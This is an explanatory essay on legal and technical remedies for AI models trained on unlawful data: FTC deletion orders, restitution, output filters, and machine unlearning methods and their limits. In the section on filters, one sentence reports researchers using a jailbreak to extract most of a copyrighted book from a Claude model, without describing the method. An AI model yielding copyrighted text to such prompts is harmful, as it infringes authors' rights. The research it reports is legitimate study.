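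*Bartz* also weakens one argument for deletion, Wilf-Townsend's doubt that damages under existing law would approach the value of a model. The $1.5 billion settlement is nearly eight times the $191 million that Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, though a successful model may be worth far more than it cost. Copyright damages can be very large because the law allows at least $750 for most infringed works, without proof of loss. Most American privacy claims have no equivalent, so the argument for deletion is stronger in privacy cases.

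In March 2025, the federal judge in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers hadn't shown harm that money couldn't repair. In *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, the lawyer Su Li draws that conclusion from the ruling. The publishers had already secured a narrower protection, Anthropic's agreement to keep the filters that stop its chatbot, Claude, from printing their lyrics.

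No court appears to have ordered an unwilling company to destroy a trained model for copyright infringement. The Munich judgment against OpenAI, issued two months after the *Bartz* settlement, comes closest, but OpenAI could in principle comply by removing only nine songs from its models.

### What the alternatives repair

Regulators and courts have several other remedies available, each suited to a different kind of harm.

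| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or a fine | Past harm that a court can price | The model, and any harm it still causes |
| Licence fee | Unpaid use of a work | Uses the owner would have refused at any price |
| Restitution | The company's profit from the wrong | Harm to the victim that earned the company nothing |
| Output filter | Copies or private details in the model's answers | The data in the weights |
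| Ban on a use | Future harm from that use | Past gains, and other uses of the model |
| Recall | Future harm from a defective product | The developer's own copy of the weights |

Restitution is the closest to what FTC officials have said they want, since it takes the developer's gain without deleting the model. Roberts discusses Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book without the clearance his contract required. The government didn't want to prove that the book had harmed it, because that might have meant revealing secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take Snepp's royalties instead, but said the remedy reached only "funds attributable to the breach". A court could similarly leave a model in service and order the developer to hand over part of the profit.

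The Court gave no guidance on separating Snepp's wrongful earnings from any he had rightfully made, so Kaminski's valuation problem also applies to restitution. Restitution can also produce very little money. If Model B earned $10 million a year in net profit, the 0.5 percent share would be $50,000. A developer losing money on its model would have no net profit to share, although a court could instead charge it the licence fees it avoided.

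A compulsory licence works better for copyright than for privacy, because a person whose medical records are in the training data may not want to license them at all. For copyright, Wilf-Townsend suggests that a court could make a developer pay each time its model produced something sufficiently close to the claimant's work. A high enough fee would also give the developer a reason to prevent copying. If a model prints a publisher's lyrics a million times a year and a good filter costs $100,000, the developer will pay a fee of 5 cents per copy, which totals $50,000, but will install the filter if the fee is 20 cents, which totals $200,000. The court would have to decide whether a text that is 80 percent identical is a copy, and someone would have to count the copies.

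Filters address that person's problem more directly, but only partly. They can catch the common ways of producing a forbidden output and still miss an unusual one. Researchers, for example, used a jailbreak to get most of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A filter is also usually separate software, so anyone who obtains the model's weights can run them without it. Further training can make the model itself less likely to produce certain outputs, but it carries a similar risk of failure and some risk to the model's other abilities. In a conversation with Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Lee also discusses machine unlearning and training-data attribution, which tries to estimate how much particular training data influenced a model.

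A ban on a particular use suits harm that comes from that use, such as Rite Aid's identification of shoppers, because it applies whichever model the company uses. Deleting one face recognition model wouldn't prevent a shop from buying another. But if a model reveals personal data in every use, a ban on one use leaves the personal data exposed in the others. A recall can cover all uses of a defective product, and it still lets the developer repair the product and sell it again.

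Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, proposes making the improperly sourced algorithm or data public instead of destroying it. This would remove the wrongdoer's exclusive advantage without wasting a useful model. It might suit a model that predicts crop yields from data taken in breach of a contract. It would be a poor remedy for Everalbum's users, because publishing their photos would add to the original wrong and publishing the model would give everyone a facial recognition tool.

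Most of these alternatives need continuing supervision. A court has to decide how often a filter may fail and recheck it whenever the developer updates the model. Courts can draw on experience from other fields. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) bases its proposals for social media and chatbot cases on nearly 100 earlier remedies, including FTC consent orders and settlements in public health and civil rights cases. Wilf-Townsend still accepts that a judge may sometimes prefer deletion because it is easier to administer.

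## The case for unlearning instead of deletion

Supporters of unlearning want to remove the unlawful data's influence from a model and keep everything else it learned. A payment or an output filter leaves that influence in place, while deletion destroys the whole model. Suppose the developer of Model B, the hypothetical image model with 10 million unlawful photos among 1 billion, could turn it into the model that the other 990 million photos would have produced. Nobody could then get anything from the model that depended on the unlawful photos. The developer would lose the $1 million in value that those photos had added, and its customers would keep a model worth $199 million. Destroying that model too would add a large cost without protecting anyone.

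*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the GDPR's right to erasure. A model usually reflects data about thousands of people or more, so the paper calls erasing the whole model at one person's request an "extreme, over-broad interpretation" of the law. Unlearning could also help developers meet legal deadlines. California, for example, gives them 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

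The argument works only if the developer really reaches the model it would have had without the data.

### When the developer has to act

Achille and colleagues sort removal methods by when the developer has to act and by what the method guarantees.

| When the developer acts | Deterministic guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| After training (reactive) | Retraining | Adjusting the finished weights |
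| Before training, to make later removal cheap (proactive) | Compartmentalization | None listed |
| Before training, to make removal unnecessary (preemptive) | Dataset emulation | Differential privacy |

A deterministic method guarantees that the data had no influence on the resulting model, while a probabilistic one guarantees only that any influence is very small. The survey also separates structural checks from empirical ones. A structural check uses the way the developer organized training to show that the data is gone, since a part of the model that never processed a photo can't have learned from it. An empirical check measures how much influence remains in the finished model.

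Dataset emulation means training a generator on the disputed data, using it to make synthetic data that differs as much as possible from the originals, and training the final model only on the synthetic data. When Achille and colleagues tried this with photos of flowers, the final model classified 52 percent correctly, compared with 96 percent for a model trained on the originals. Even with better accuracy, the method might not satisfy a regulator, because the Rite Aid order covers anything derived from the disputed images, which would naturally include synthetic ones.

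Differential privacy adds noise during training so that any result is almost equally likely with or without any one record. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. If one record can make a result at most 10.5 percent more likely (a factor of e^0.1), the limit for 100 records is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a single record's influence is never zero, because a model that no record could influence would learn nothing. An order that covers any model developed "in part" with the data makes no exception for small influences.

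### Sharded training and orders for data in bulk

Compartmentalization is the main way to achieve exact unlearning, which produces a model with the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. The standard example is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2019.

1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
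2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. When a user submits an input, all the models process it, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.

To remove a record, the developer finds its shard and retrains that shard's model without the record, starting from the last checkpoint before the record's slice. The other models never processed the record, so they can stay as they are.

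With 20 shards, removing one record means retraining on about a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less, cutting the expected work by at most a third under the paper's assumptions. Removing a record from the last slice takes little retraining, but removing one from the first slice means retraining the whole shard.

The saving shrinks as the number of records grows. Suppose there are S shards and the developer has to remove K records, each placed at random. A given record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K records miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

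S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

| Records to remove | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. Sharding stopped saving time once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards. They considered this acceptable because they had individual requests in mind, which they expected to affect about one record in a million.

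A regulator's order is different because it covers data in bulk. The order against Everalbum covered the photos of every user of its app. If Model B's developer had spread its 10 million unlawful photos at random over 20 shards, each shard would contain about 500,000 of them, and the developer would have to retrain the models for all 20. Using 1,000 shards wouldn't help, since each would still contain about 10,000. But if the developer had kept those photos in a shard of their own, it could drop that shard's model from the vote and retrain nothing.

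Sharding by source would therefore suit regulators, but it can produce worse models. Achille and colleagues warn that a model trained on one kind of data overfits to it, and that several such models combined may perform much worse than one model trained on everything. They recommend varied shards and a large "safe core" of data that nobody is likely to dispute. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to want removed. A company deceiving its users could probably guess which records those were, but setting them apart would create evidence against it.

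Even random sharding reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On two simple tasks, classifying shopping records and reading house numbers, SISA with 20 shards removed data 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times faster, and the system's top five guesses included the right category 19 percentage points less often. In a related test with 10 shards, starting from a model already trained on public data nearly closed this accuracy gap. Many companies build specialized models this way, so SISA is more practical for a product like Everalbum's than the ImageNet result suggests.

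### Language models designed for removal

*FlexOlmo* (2025) is one of two recent designs that apply the same idea to language models. It uses a mixture of experts, a model made of several sub-networks with a router that chooses which ones process each input. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data, and the developer combines the experts afterwards. If an owner withdraws, the developer can leave out that owner's expert without further training. In tests on models of up to 37 billion parameters, adding the owners' experts to an expert trained on public data improved results by 41 percent on average. This design would work well if a court ruled against one large supplier, but it would be impractical for a million separate authors because each would need an expert.

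*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses that problem with a model that treats each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. In each layer, every article activates 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 others, called sinks, from a pool of 8,000. The shared neurons come to store information that many articles repeat, while an article's sinks store what only that article contains. To remove an article, the developer switches off its sinks.

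The researchers compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Both models mostly lost facts they could have learned only from that article, and kept facts that appeared elsewhere or that they could infer. The researchers also tested two common methods that adjust an ordinary model's weights after training. With these methods, knowledge from related articles declined about as fast as knowledge from the target article.

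Switching sinks off leaves the article's information in the weights, so a regulator might want the developer to erase the sinks permanently. Erasing one article's sinks is nearly harmless, because they are only 1.25 percent of the pool. With many articles, the SISA problem returns. Sinks are assigned at random and can overlap, so erasing those of 55 articles would wipe out about half of the pool (1 − 0.9875^55 ≈ 0.5) and damage what the model knows about all the other articles. A developer could avoid this by treating everything from one supplier as a single source, but it would have to decide that before training.

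The Wikipedia model is evidence that the design works, but at 1 billion parameters it is tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show that a leading developer could adopt the design now. Neither design helps if a company has already trained its model in the ordinary way, because the company then has to adjust the finished weights.

### What an approximate guarantee promises

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles the retrained reference model. The usual mathematical standard has two parameters, ε and δ. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and T the model that retraining without the forget set produces. Both are random. For every set R of possible models, the standard requires that

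P(U in R) ≤ e^ε × P(T in R) + δ

and

P(T in R) ≤ e^ε × P(U in R) + δ.

Unlearning and retraining must be about equally likely to produce any given kind of model. Suppose R is the set of models that reveal a certain person's address, and retraining would produce such a model 1 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1, unlearning may produce one at most about 1.1 percent of the time, plus δ, a small allowance for cases in which the limit on the ratio fails. If both parameters are zero, the unlearning is exact.

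The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. Achille and colleagues explain this with a statistical test for whether a record was used in training. If the test has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the guarantee limits its chance of detecting a record that did leave a trace to at most e^ε × 5 percent, ignoring δ. That limit is 5.5 percent for ε = 0.1, barely above the false alarm rate, and 13.6 percent for ε = 1. For ε = 3 it exceeds 100 percent, so the guarantee rules out nothing. A regulator who accepted "certified unlearning" without specifying ε could be accepting a very weak guarantee.

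Requiring a smaller ε can make the model less accurate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical limit on this loss of accuracy that is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to remove. Halving ε doubles the limit. Removing 10 percent of the data instead of 1 percent multiplies it by 100, which is another reason why methods designed for individual requests may not suit bulk orders.

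### Certified removal and where the proof stops

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, showed how to meet this standard for simple linear models. Training such a model is like finding the lowest point of a smooth bowl, where height is the model's error. Removing a record changes the bowl's shape and moves the lowest point. The method measures the new bowl's slope and curvature at the old lowest point, then uses them to jump to where the new one should be, a move called a Newton step.

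The average of a set of numbers is a simple example, because it is the value w that makes the sum of (w − x)² smallest. To remove the 30 from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the method starts at their average, 10. There the slope contributed by the 30 is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, and the four remaining numbers have a curvature of 2 × 4 = 8. The Newton step gives

10 + (−40)/8 = 5,

which is exactly the average of the remaining numbers.

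For other linear models, such as those that predict a yes-or-no answer, the bowl isn't a perfect parabola, so the jump lands slightly off. The error shrinks as the training set grows, but its direction could still reveal something about the removed record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random tilt to the bowl during the original training, large enough to hide the error, which lets them prove a value of ε. The possible error grows with each removal, so after enough removals it will exceed what the tilt can hide, and the developer will have to retrain.

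The proof depends on the bowl having a single lowest point. The error of a deep network has many valleys, and training without the record could have ended in a different one, which a local measurement of slope and curvature can't detect. Size is also a problem, because the curvature of a model with d weights is a table of d × d numbers, or 10^18 for a model with 1 billion weights. Developers can avoid this by freezing most of a network and certifying only a linear final layer, but then the guarantee doesn't cover data that shaped the frozen part.

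Later work has extended the proofs, though not to large language models. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees for models with many valleys required a measure of smoothness that is hard to compute for a modern network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that newer methods avoid this by adding noise during fine-tuning. But the strongest results still concern simple models. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the record in question, but its full guarantee for noisy training covers only ridge regression, a linear method. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses regression with linear models as its working example. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, lists guarantees of forgetting as an open challenge, along with scaling to models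 with billions of parameters.

### Unlearning in large language models

Without a usable proof, most researchers train the finished language model a little further and then test whether it has forgotten. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word in its data, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set, the data to be unlearned. The loss for a word with probability p is −log p, so lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.7 to 4.6, and the loss keeps rising without limit as p approaches zero. The procedure has no built-in way to stop at the loss that a model retrained without the forget set would have.

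Developers usually train on some retained data at the same time to limit the damage, a combination called gradient difference. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's score on the knowledge it had to forget fell from 88 to 36, but its score on the knowledge it had to keep also fell, from 53 to 39, and the measure of gibberish in its answers rose from 0.2 to 54.7. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, so a developer who reported only that score would have missed most of the harm.

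Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique that developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. It treats text from the forget set as a rejected answer, and it makes smaller updates as the model's probability for that text falls further below the original model's, which makes a collapse less likely. Related methods also train the model to prefer a replacement answer, such as "I don't know".

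Other methods alter internal representations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They train the model to produce distorted representations when asked about the target, so the later layers have little usable information for an answer. The model keeps its normal representations for other subjects.

Researchers often compare these methods on TOFU, which *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes as a benchmark that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of information about them, and researchers can train a reference model without some of them using little compute. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's answers with the reference model's. A p-value near zero means the answers clearly differ, while a value above a threshold such as 0.1 means the test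 found no clear difference.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reproduces older results in which none of five standard methods reached 0.1, even when removing only 1 percent of the authors. Gradient ascent scored 0.007. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a newer method called UNLEARN passed on three model families and kept their other abilities close to the original level. None of six other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, did both.

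Several other papers report progress. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer to find the words in each passage that carry the information, so that the method leaves ordinary words alone. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it scored 91.7 for unlearning quality on TOFU, 5.8 points above the next best method, and had the highest MMLU score of the methods compared. It also came first with a different model on a test about real people and other real subjects, but scored only 58.7. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) reduced a model's ability to continue copyrighted books more than competing methods did, and also kept the highest MMLU score. But when its main setting is adjusted to retain more, the model generally forgets less.

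These methods take much less computation than retraining, though the best one may not take the least. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) came closest to the retrained model on one TOFU measure, using more computation than its rivals but significantly less than retraining. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents a method that saves computation by stopping automatically, so the developer doesn't have to train for too long and then compare saved checkpoints. They report competitive results with a fraction of the usual computation. In their tests, larger models kept more of their other abilities, which is encouraging for commercial use.

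Unlearning saves the most computation when only a small share of the training data is unlawful, which is also when Wilf-Townsend's test favours keeping the model. If Model B's developer made five passes over the 10 million unlawful photos and an equal number of lawful ones, it would process 100 million photos, about a tenth of the number in one pass of retraining. For Model A, 9 million of the 10 million photos are unlawful, so retraining on the remaining 1 million would take less computation than a single unlearning pass over the 9 million.

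The published results are weaker evidence for a case like Model B than they may seem. Researchers mostly work with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and TOFU tests whether a model can forget something it learned in a brief final stage of training. A regulator may be concerned with data that a company used from the start, so that every later update built on it. Some stricter tests have also produced less favourable results. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, and no setting they tried passed the only comparison that they had both validated and used to judge all three.

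### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

"Unlearning" can mean removing the data's influence, so that the model becomes what it would have been without the data. It can also mean suppressing certain outputs, so that the model no longer produces a particular text, face or set of instructions. Bogen and colleagues argue that doing one does not accomplish the other.

Output filters suppress unwanted output without removing anything from the model, but removing data may not prevent that output either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed their own photos from places such as Disney World. Removing every unlicensed Disney picture from another generator might therefore not stop it from drawing the character. A retrained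 model can also infer a person's health condition from data about similar people if a user supplies that person's age and address.

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because they directly lower the probability of certain outputs. It classifies methods that distort internal representations as "obfuscation". A model retrained without some documents would answer questions about them as well as it could from its other knowledge, rather than refusing or producing gibberish. A test that rewards a model for getting every such question wrong can therefore give its best score to a model unlike the retrained one.

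Suppression can also leave a company with most of what it gained. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to maths problems without permission. The developer could stop the model from answering those problems and still have a model that is better at maths. If the model wouldn't have had that ability without the solutions, removing their influence means removing the ability too.

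### What each legal complaint needs

The right aim depends on what the company did wrong.

| Complaint | Aim that fits | Why the other aim is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained on data it had no right to use | Removal | Suppression lets the company keep what the model learned |
| The model reveals someone's private details | Suppression, and removal if others can get the weights | A retrained model may still infer the details |
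| The model prints close copies of a work | Suppression | Quotations and other copies may remain in the training data |
| The weights themselves contain an unlawful copy | Removal | A filter leaves the weights unchanged |
| The model gives dangerous instructions | Suppression | The model can combine harmless facts from many sources |

Everalbum's case mainly required removal, because the FTC objected to how the company had obtained and kept the photos, not to anything the model revealed. Bogen and colleagues agree that suppression may be irrelevant if the problem is a lack of consent. It may then be acceptable for the model to infer things about a person, as long as the inferences come from data that others agreed to share.

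Even removal requires someone to decide which records belong in the forget set. If a user asks a company to remove photos of them, the company has to decide whether to include family pictures or street scenes with the user in the background. It also has to find the photos, and large training sets rarely record who is in each picture. An order like the one against Everalbum is easier to apply because it covers all the data from a particular app.

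European law gives some support to suppression. As Bogen and colleagues explain, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to be forgotten required Google to keep the disputed links out of search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage. A developer could argue that a chatbot's output filter does the same thing. But the EDPB's test for an anonymous model also covers the weights, so a filter alone wouldn't be enough to pass it. The operator may also have to keep a copy of someone's address so that the filter can block it.

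In copyright cases, it is hard to define what the model must not produce. Infringement depends on whether two works are substantially similar, which courts judge case by case and no formula captures. A filter strict enough to block every picture resembling Spiderman would probably also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in red and blue. A developer might offer a retrained model as evidence that its model would have produced the same picture without the artist's work. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies of the work, or pictures derived from it, may still be in the training data.

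Removing training data is least suited to complaints about dangerous knowledge. A developer can remove a document that describes the structure of the smallpox virus, but a model could still work out formulas for toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to explain it.

Bogen and colleagues concluded that technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly soon, and advised judges and regulators to expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. The Wikipedia experiment by Ghosal and colleagues is a partial answer, since it nearly matched the results of retraining at almost no cost, but the method only helps developers who prepare for removal before they train.

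A regulator ordering unlearning also has to word the order carefully, because researchers disagree about what the term means. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specified records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls that "untraining", and uses "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only examples. Untraining three of the thousand cat photos in a model's training data would leave it able to recognize cats, while unlearning cats in this second sense would remove that ability. An order to "unlearn" Everalbum's photos could mean either that the model must lose what those photos added or that it must stop recognizing faces. To get the first result, the order would have to identify the photos and require a model equivalent to one trained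 without them.

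## How regulators checked that models were deleted

To check that a company has deleted a model, the FTC relies mainly on a sworn certification, a written statement under penalty of perjury that the company has deleted what the order covers. Its orders also allow it to investigate further in several ways.

### What the orders let the FTC check

The FTC's order against Everalbum, issued on May 7, 2021, contains the basic provisions for verifying deletion. The company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days, until August 5, to swear that it had deleted face embeddings and models. After a year, it also had to file a sworn compliance report describing "in detail whether and how" it was complying with each provision.

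The company has ten days after a written request from FTC staff to produce records for copying or submit another sworn report. Staff may interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk, and may pose as customers or suppliers without warning. The FTC also keeps its ordinary powers to compel evidence, which it can use if someone refuses an interview.

The company has to create "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance" for ten years and keep each one for five. The order doesn't specify what those records should be for a deleted model. They could include a list of its copies or a log of the commands that erased them. The order lasts 20 years, but read literally, it lets the company discard its records of an August 2021 deletion in August 2026, almost 15 years before the order ends.

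If the company breaks the order, the FTC can sue for a civil penalty of up to $43,792 per violation, the maximum after a January 2021 inflation adjustment. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so keeping a forbidden model for a year could cost up to about $16 million. Ring's order came from a federal court, which kept the power to enforce it, so a judge could hold Ring in contempt for violating it.

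The orders against Ring and Rite Aid add an outside assessor and a yearly certification by the chief executive.

| Requirement | Everalbum (2021) | Ring (2023) | Rite Aid (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement that the models are gone | Within 90 days | Within 90 days | Within 45 days |
| Sworn compliance report | After one year | After one year | After one year |
| Period for creating records | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
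| Time to keep each record | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Chief executive's certification | None | Yearly for 20 years | Yearly |
| What an outside assessor reviews | No assessor | Privacy and data security program | Information security program |

An FTC official has to approve each assessor. The assessor must identify the evidence behind every finding, state how many hours each team member worked, and give the agency any document it asks for, even a confidential one. But neither assessor has to check the deletion, because the deletion clause in both orders is separate from the program that the assessor reviews.

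An assessor might still find leftover data by chance. Rite Aid's security program must include a yearly inventory of the systems that have access to consumers' information, which the FTC defines to include images of their faces. The inventory could reveal a forgotten database of shoppers' photos, but it is less likely to reveal a forgotten model, because a file of weights doesn't obviously count as information about an individual consumer. Ring's program has the same gap, since it protects customers' recordings, login details and payment numbers.

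The yearly certifications cover the whole order, including the deletion clause. Ring's chief executive must certify that the company knows of no material breach it hasn't disclosed to the FTC. Rite Aid's certification is more lenient because it leaves out breaches the company has already corrected. If Rite Aid's staff had found an old model on a backup server and erased it, the chief executive could have signed the next certification without mentioning the model.

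### Paravision's compliance report

The public doesn't normally see a company's compliance report without filing a freedom of information request. The World Privacy Forum, a US privacy group, had been asking the FTC for years to publish these reports, according to its *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). It asked again in its comment on the Everalbum settlement. The FTC replied that it would publish Everalbum's report, subject to redactions for trade secrets and similar information, because of the "substantial public interest" in the deletion requirement (FTC, 2021). It did not promise to publish the sworn deletion statements that the company would file first.

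Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. The report Paravision filed is ten pages long, and much of it reproduces the text of the order. Doug Aley, the chief executive, dated it May 5, 2022, two days before the order's first anniversary. An exhibit contains more than 30 forms in which staff acknowledged receiving a copy of the order.

Paravision deals with the deletion in one sentence, reporting that it "timely submitted written statements" confirming that it had deleted "the data required" under the three parts of the deletion clause. The third part covers models, so "data" presumably includes them, but the sentence doesn't mention models. Paravision also doesn't say how many models it had, where it kept the copies, who erased them, or how.

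The law firm Skadden (2021) describes a fourth dataset that Everalbum compiled in August 2019, which left out faces from the photos of users who had not agreed to face recognition. Everalbum used the resulting model both in its app and to build the services it sold under the Paravision name. The compliance report does not make clear when the company erased that model, or whether it had trained others on the three earlier datasets. The order required the company to report "whether and how" it had complied, but Paravision said only that it had deleted what was required, not how.

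The FTC may have looked into the matter even though the report is short. Its staff could have asked for more information, and this document wouldn't include their questions or the answers. The earlier sworn statements may also contain more detail, although the order required them only to confirm the deletion and describe anything the company was keeping for legal reasons.

Paravision states that its newer products use technology that "was not trained on any Covered Information" collected through the Ever app. It says it trained the technology on public datasets, images of employees who had given written consent, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. The suppliers' contracts require them to obtain consent. FTC staff could compare this account with purchase records and training logs, so it is easier to check than the statement about deletion.

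But the account covers only what Paravision sells, so it would still be true if the company had kept an old model for internal research. Read literally, it might also be true of some derived models. For example, if the company had trained a new model to reproduce the embeddings that the old one computed for faces in a public dataset, the new model would never have processed an Ever photo. There is no evidence that Paravision did either, but its report doesn't rule them out.

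The timing also made an inspection difficult. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* notes that by May 2021 the company said it had deleted the training data and algorithms. It had agreed to follow the proposed terms from the day it signed the settlement, months before the FTC made the order final. If it had deleted everything by then, an inspector arriving after the final order would have found no models and would have had to rely on the company's records to learn what had been there.

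Paravision states in its sworn report that it closed the Ever app on September 30, 2020, "approximately nine months" before the order, but the gap was just over seven months. The mistake suggests that a sworn report can contain careless errors, though it has no bearing on whether the company deleted its models.

Paravision also mentions its high ranking in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, in which the US standards institute NIST compares companies' software. The ranking shows that the company's model is accurate, but not which photos it was trained on. A fall in accuracy soon after the deletion would be some evidence that the company had replaced its model. Steady results would be harder to interpret, because the replacement might be as accurate as the original.

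### What other companies had to report

The FTC's promise to publish applied only to Everalbum. The orders against the other companies are public and show what each company had to file, but they don't include the filings.

WW and Kurbo had to report in more detail on children's data than on models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), they had to describe how they notified parents, state how many accounts received notice, and confirm that they had destroyed the data for which parents had not given consent. For models, the clause quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* required only a sworn statement "confirming such deletion or destruction". Edmodo's order also required more detail on children's data than on models.

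According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, nothing indicated whether the Kurbo clause applied to any algorithms, or which ones. A bare confirmation wouldn't settle that, because a company that had never built a model could sign nearly the same statement as one that had destroyed a valuable model. The FTC could have learned which orders had any effect by requiring each company to list the models it had deleted or swear that it had none.

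Ring had to name an affected model only if the company claimed that deleting it was technically infeasible, so the FTC would not necessarily learn which models Ring had destroyed. The order also didn't require Ring to explain in its statement, due by September 14, 2023, how it had searched for models built from the annotated videos. The FTC would have needed that information to judge whether the statement was complete.

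The Rite Aid order provided for a second source of information. The company had to tell vendors and other recipients to delete their copies, and it had to send the agency any replies. If a vendor confirmed deleting a model that Rite Aid had never mentioned, the agency would have a reason to ask questions. However, the vendors didn't have to swear to their replies or explain how they had deleted anything.

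Bankruptcy makes deletion orders harder to enforce. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023 and again in May 2025, and it closed its last stores later that year. The order binds Rite Aid's successors and requires the company to notify the FTC within 14 days of any new bankruptcy petition, which gives the agency a chance to object before the company sells servers or data. But the engineers who know where the copies are can still leave, and a company that has shut down can't pay for 20 years of assessments.

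The FTC's order relied on Cambridge Analytica to swear that it had deleted its algorithms, even though the firm was already bankrupt and hadn't responded to the complaint. FTC staff also had the right to copy data from some of the firm's computer equipment, so they could check for leftover algorithms themselves if they could find the equipment.

### Clarifai's certification

In the OkCupid case, Clarifai certified a deletion that no order had required it to make. In 2014, OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly 3 million user photos, along with location and demographic data. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, had asked for the data, and some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid made no formal agreement with Clarifai and did not restrict how Clarifai could use the photos.

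The FTC's settlement with OkCupid and Match Group, announced on March 30, 2026, bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The agency didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai was not a party to the settlement. Lawyers at Venable, cited by The Next Web, note that the settlement doesn't require an ongoing compliance program or notice to the people affected.

Clarifai nevertheless gave the FTC a certification on April 7 that the OkCupid data was gone. Reuters, which saw the document, reported this in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On April 16, Clarifai told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had never shared the photos and had also deleted any models it had trained on them. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but criticized the FTC for settling for too little.

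As Reuters describes them, Clarifai's statement to the FTC was about the data, and its explicit assurance about models went to a member of Congress. Reuters doesn't report that Clarifai made either statement under oath. The company also didn't respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them.

Clarifai's assurance does not cover derived models. A company can keep photos to itself and still license a model trained on them or use that model to help train another, and Clarifai had 12 years to do so. A face recognition model from 2014 would have been badly outdated by 2026, so Clarifai may have given up little by deleting it. Any benefit passed on to newer models would have been worth more, but the reported statements don't address whether there was any.

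The FTC has less leverage over Clarifai than it had over Everalbum. Clarifai is not under an order that carries daily penalties or lets staff demand records within ten days, so the agency would probably have to open a new investigation to check the company's claims. It showed little public interest in doing so. Its spokesperson, Joe Simonson, called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats", but he was responding to criticism of the settlement, not commenting on whether Clarifai had deleted the models.

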